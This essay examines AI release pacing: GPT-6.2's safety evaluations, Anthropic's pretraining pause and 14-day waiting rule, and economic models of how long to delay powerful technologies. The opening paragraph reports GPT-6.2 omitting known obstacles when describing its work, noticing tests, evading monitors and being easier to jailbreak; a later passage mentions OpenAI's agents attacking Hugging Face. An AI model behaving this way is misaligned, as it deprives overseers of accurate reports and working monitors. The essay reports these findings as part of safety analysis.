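GPT-6.2 was not clearly safer than the model customers already had. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors. It was easier to jailbreak at first, though OpenAI partly corrected this before release. Zvi thinks equal scores on tests like these mean OpenAI is losing ground, because each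 new model is harder to test.

The delay spared the public a model that OpenAI considered worse than GPT-6, but seven weeks were not enough to produce one that was better in the ways that had caused concern. The delay set OpenAI back only modestly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its model then beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost.

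### What Anthropic postponed in November

On 30 November Amodei described several delays at Anthropic in the second part of his essay on pacing. News reports sometimes confused two of them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, first says that the company is pausing the release of its latest model, then gives the length as six weeks. But the six weeks apply to the start of pretraining for its next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January.

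Amodei says Anthropic is pausing pretraining for six weeks because it decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it could then provide. No incident or specific threat prompted the pause, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

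Anthropic has used the time partly to move the staff mentioned earlier to safety and related work. It also found and repaired over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though this figure doesn't show how serious the problems were. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers and is gradually replacing other suppliers' software with its own, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its engineers could repair their own systems within weeks, whereas in Project Glasswing, volunteers elsewhere had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

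The other delay affects finished models and is closer to what most people would call delaying a release. Anthropic delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. This pause ends when the filters improve. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it continued testing. Neither measure stopped it from selling new products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had updated both Mythos and Fable in recent months.

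Amodei also announced a rule, which he called an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

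### Reasons to doubt the training delay

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost by postponing the training. Tech Trenches notes that the company's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. It is harder to tell what it would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. That is possible, since Fable 5.2 came out in November, and Anthropic would lose less from a pause if it had computers to spare.

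Anthropic's public statements may soon be easier to check, because evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company and could compare them with its training schedule. METR has already used its access to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If so, a six-week delay in late 2026 held back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

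Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, after falling below their flotation price of $83 the week before. But the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Still, the price suggests that shareholders did not expect a six-week delay to seriously harm the business, which might reassure a company that fears its shareholders' reaction.

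Competitors did not follow Anthropic's example straight away. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. Such limits might matter a great deal later, but they would not slow developers whose models are still below them. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo the next day.

### How much time Anthropic's measures could buy

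Lifland's estimates come from the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of AI progress. In that model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research continues. UA.News reports that Amodei wrote in his notes that smaller-scale research would make up for part of the delay but by no means all of it. The two views are hard to reconcile, though Amodei was talking about Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland about when dangerous AI arrives anywhere.

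The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland expects that it would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that could do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He warns that these figures are the middle values of very wide ranges.

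Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same mathematical model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model in turn. But it is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same mathematical model, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

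The real effect of Anthropic's rule could be smaller for two reasons. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it covers every small improvement to a model, while Anthropic will wait only after a model that advances the frontier. Anthropic can also end the experiment at any time.

Amodei hoped in September that pacing would gain an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, if developers wait 14 days before using each new model in their research, each day of waiting postpones superintelligence by about 2.6 days. With a 60-day wait, that falls to about 2.1 days. Even if it fell no further with longer waits, developers would have to wait nearly six months with each model to gain one year.

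## How long should a release wait?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry in France, studied decisions that can't be undone, such as building on unspoilt land. People who leave a valley alone this year can still build on it next year. If they may learn more about what the valley is worth by then, waiting has a benefit that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting.

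### A release in two periods

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, society gains 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, society loses 30 in each period that people use it. One period of use is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Suppose also that everybody learns after one period of use whether the technology is harmful.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
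|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and withdraw it if it proves harmful | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait one period, and learn the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait one period, and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If people can withdraw the technology, releasing it now is the best choice, however much the developer might learn by waiting. If they can't, releasing it now has an expected value of 4 and waiting has an expected value of 2 + 6*q*, where *q* is the chance that the developer learns the truth by waiting. Waiting is then better only when *q* is above one third.

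Many releases fall between these extremes. If the chance of being able to withdraw the technology is *r*, releasing it now is worth 4 + 6*r*, and waiting is better only if *q* is greater than *r* + 1/3. Published weights have an *r* of 0. A new model that runs on its developer's own computers might have an *r* of 0.9, and then waiting can't be better even if it is certain to reveal the truth. But *r* falls as people come to depend on a product, so a developer that plans to correct mistakes after release should ask how long it will be able to do so.

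These results also depend on the harm being modest. If a harmful technology did 100 of harm to society each period instead of 30, the average loss in the first period of use would be 12, and even a release that people could withdraw would be worth −4 in total. Never releasing would be better, and waiting to learn whether the technology is harmful would be better still. A model that could help somebody make a virus may be such a case, because the damage could come before anyone switched the model off.

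Waiting can also give developers time to make the technology safer. Suppose they learn nothing about whether the original version was harmful, but reduce the chance of harm from 20%. If nobody can withdraw the technology, waiting is better than releasing now once that chance is below 15%. In this example, safety work that removes just over a quarter of the risk justifies giving up half of the time in which people could have used the technology.

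The chance of learning by waiting is usually the hardest number to estimate when deciding how long to delay a release. American officials learned that thalidomide was dangerous while they kept it off sale, but only because patients elsewhere were taking it. Economists who have studied the release of AI disagree mainly about how large this chance is.

### If the danger shows itself in time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that improves faster than the old one and could spread to every industry. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology carries a hidden danger, which would appear after 20 years on average. When the danger appears, each industry using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old one. In the industries that can't switch back, yearly damage ranges from one to five times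 what each produces with the technology.

On these figures, the chance of a hidden danger falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Society should therefore start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage and add the others as it becomes more confident. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best schedule brings the new one to every industry in about 40 years.

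If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the best path takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman call this result paradoxical and give two reasons for it. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when a technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. Faster improvement does justify an earlier start, after about 9 years instead of 18 by their formula, but it delays the point at which half of all industries should have adopted the technology from 35 years to about 47. The paradox disappears in industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, and faster improvement there justifies faster adoption.

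Private firms would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media companies could profit from AI that produced disinformation, and so be among the first to use it. A government could correct this with a tax for each industry, but it would need to know a great deal about each one. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman see a similar idea in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.

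Acemoglu and Lensman's weakest assumption is that a danger appears equally quickly whether one firm uses the technology or everybody does, so a society that waits learns as much as one that goes ahead. They defend this as a simplification, because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology spreads. That is fair for hacking, which developers can test in a laboratory, but much less plausible for harms that depend on how people behave, such as a chatbot encouraging somebody's delusions. The figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. The 20% starting risk, for instance, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

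### If people learn only from use

Gans (2024) asks how people find out about AI's harms. If regulators learn mainly from real use, waiting teaches them little, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology when they find a problem.

The two-period example gives the same answer. If waiting reveals nothing, *q* is 0, so releasing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 2, even though nobody can undo the release. The weakness is that somebody has to suffer the harm that everybody else learns from.

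Developers can also learn from use without releasing the technology to everybody. Suppose releasing it to a tenth of its eventual users in the first period is enough to reveal whether it is harmful. This gains 0.2 in the first period. If the technology is safe, developers release it to everybody in the second period, which adds 8 on average. If it is harmful, the first users are stuck with it, which loses 0.6 on average. The total is 7.6, almost as good as learning the truth without releasing anything. In general, the total is 8 − 4*f* when the first release reaches a fraction *f* of users, so the best first release is the smallest one that reveals whether the technology is harmful.

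But a small group will not reveal every harm. If the developer learns nothing from the first tenth and then releases the technology to everyone, the total is only 2.2. The small release beats an immediate full one if its chance of revealing the truth is above one third, the same threshold as before. A few hundred testers may well notice that a chatbot flatters them, but detecting a change in how a country's teenagers spend their time may take millions of users and several years.

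### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. Some information comes from scaling up and some from the passage of time, and some side effects may appear only when people have used enough of the technology for long enough.

The firm and the regulator want different things. Suppose the firm in the two-period example gains the full 10 when the technology is safe but bears only a third of the harm when it is not. If the technology is irreversible, the firm can expect 12 from releasing it at once and only 8 from waiting to learn whether it is safe. The firm will therefore release, although waiting is worth twice as much to society as releasing. The regulator also has to make rules without knowing what the firm has learned or exactly what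 the firm wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how far the firm may scale up by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and charges the firm nothing for scaling up to that level. A firm that knows no more than the regulator will go no faster than the regulator wants. A firm that goes slower is probably holding back because it has learned something worrying. Since the firm cares less about harm than society does, anything that worries the firm should worry society more, so society gains from the firm's caution.

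They also prove that, among rules with the same guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never later have reason to replace, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels. This matters because a company may ignore a limit that it expects the government to drop.

The mathematical model can also include safety work that makes a harmful technology safe over time, with repairs taking longer once the technology is more widely used. Slowing down then gives people time both to learn about the danger and to reduce it.

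The proof assumes that the firm loses something when the technology is harmful and knows at least as much as the regulator. It considers only one firm, and if a competitor abroad can scale up freely, society may gain little from slowing the firm at home. The proof also doesn't help a regulator choose a number, such as the 60 to 90 days between models that Amodei wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Writing in June 2026, they thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month.

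### A head start for defenders

When a release helps both attackers and defenders, it matters who gets the technology first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between an AI developer, a defender who repairs software and an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. The developer moves first, choosing how many weeks the defender will have a new AI model before the attacker gets it. It can also release the model to both at once or withhold it from both.

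The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws over 48 weeks. Each week, each side tries one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on its AI model. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and send out a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the software to see what the patch fixed. Researchers can solve such a game exactly by working backwards from the last week.

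The language model GPT-5.1 estimated the chances of success from benchmark results while playing five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. It estimated, for example, that an attacker with Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 14% chance each week of turning a known flaw into a working attack, compared with 26% for one with Claude Mythos Preview. A step with a 25% weekly chance takes four weeks on average, so these estimates give a rough idea of how long each side needs for a single flaw.

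| Who has which model | Average time until the attacker can strike | Average time until the defender sends out a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better models speed up both sides, but they help the attacker more. In the full game with two flaws, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the defender is hardly better off. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's losses fall by more than a quarter. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit when their model is better than the attackers', but not when both sides get a better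 one. Withholding the model from everybody therefore does not help the defender either.

They attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps. That seems to be only part of the reason, since by the panel's figures the defender would usually finish first with GPT-4o. In the panel's estimates, the attacker is quicker with the newer models mainly because the panel thinks those models have improved most at writing attacks.

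For Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice is to give defenders the model 24 weeks early. That reduces the attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had roughly two months before the public got a comparable model.

The 168-day figure is much less certain than the case for some head start. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 84 days. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the panel's estimates for the one-flaw game, some head start was best in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each earlier model. But they based the variation on disagreements within the panel, which consisted of five copies of one language model that may share the same mistakes. The best length also depends on how much each week of delay costs the developer. No public data exist on this, so they assumed a cost equal to 5%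 of the damage done in a week by a flaw that nobody has patched. The conversion from rounds of the game to real weeks is also approximate.

The game also leaves out rival developers. The attacker stays one generation behind until the developer chooses otherwise, but in practice a rival could end a 168-day head start early by publishing the weights of an equally good model. A lone developer also has commercial reasons to choose a shorter head start than is best for society.

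Much of the benefit depends on how fast defenders work. The results were most sensitive to how quickly they write and test patches, which fits Anthropic's experience with volunteers who could not keep up with its reports. How quickly users install patches also matters. With two flaws, the attacker may get more than half of its working attacks by studying patches if users install them slowly, but it gets almost none that way if they install them within about two weeks.

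Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, asks how to make defenders use a head start. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank has to keep finding and repairing them, while the attacker needs only one. The bank's legal liability for a breach determines how hard it works during a head start.

Making the bank pay for all the harm is not always best. The attacker will hurry if it expects the bank to repair its software quickly, and the bank may then spend more on extra defence than society gains from it. A longer head start lets the bank do more of the work before the attacker can begin, so heavier liability makes sense, and with a long enough head start, full liability is best. If the public would gain a lot from access to the model, a shorter head start with lighter liability may be better. Gans also finds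 that when AI gets better at finding flaws for both sides, staged access becomes the right choice in more cases, but the head start need not be longer.

These results hold when the bank has few flaws to begin with, which may not describe a typical company. Liability also works best on organisations that can afford to respond. A bank facing a large bill can hire more engineers, but a volunteer who maintains free software might give up.

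### Lives lost while waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures the harm of waiting in lives. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make the risk of human extinction from AI a serious subject, now points out that 170,000 people die every day. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure every disease and stop people ageing. He compares launching it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

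Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everybody or give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for as long as they live. Survivors would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching immediately would give people more expected years than never launching if the chance of survival times 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when the risk of extinction is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to survivors' lives, the limit would be 33%.

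The calculation changes if safety work can reduce the risk of catastrophe during the wait, though some people who would have benefited from an earlier launch will die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it drops by about 2 percentage points in the first year. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average, which gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying that year. Since a launch would have had an 80% chance of going well, waiting the year also lowers each person's chance of benefiting by about 2 points. The two effects nearly balance, and the best wait is about 8 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%.

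| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when the risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor useless. Valuing the near future more than the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it.

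The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year makes these waits too short. About 62 million people die each year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With a rate of 0.76%, the same formula lengthens the 8-month wait to about 11 years. The right answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged.

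Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest soon after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. He recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing before its full deployment. Amodei similarly thinks a pause is more useful once researchers have capable models to study.

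Tests can make a pause more useful, because developers can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. Testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 1.3 years to 3.2 in another. Tests would help less if the system could detect them, as some of today's models often can.

Bostrom's paper lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, secret projects or less careful countries might continue the work, or a government might build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and never end it. He prefers a pause by the leading developer, which would end by itself when a rival caught up. But the leading American developers are so close together that none could pause alone for 1.3 years without losing its lead.

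The same trade-off between speed and danger arises in science generally. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares the past benefits of science with the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. If civilisation is not at risk, faster science is worthwhile unless it raises annual mortality by more than about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly 12 million deaths a year. The best forecasts Clancy found were well below that. If civilisation is at risk, the answer depends largely on which forecasters one believes, because specialists put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than generalists with good forecasting records did.

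### People who are not yet alive

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and that choice affects his answer more than any other. He says he would not endorse this view as the whole truth and has left the interests of future generations for later work. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Counting future generations could make the best waiting time much longer. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), takes the long-term survival of humanity as the goal. In its model, waiting is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds of a safe launch by more than the risk from other dangers in the meantime. Suppose those dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until that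 risk is just under 1%. Bostrom's table gives 8 months for the same starting risk and rate of progress.

Binder was surprised by how easily it could be reasonable to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole would, so making AI somewhat safer might encourage them to launch it sooner.

Some of Bostrom's critics object to leaving out future generations. In a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that by the simple rule, people in 1700 should have accepted a 95% chance of extinction for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years. If they had gone extinct, nobody born since would have existed. This is a strong objection to using the rule alone, but Bostrom does not claim that anyone should.

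Another reader pointed out that, besides a long life, people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives might roughly cancel out. This reply doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue, which he again leaves for later work.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the people whose interests Bostrom's paper counts.
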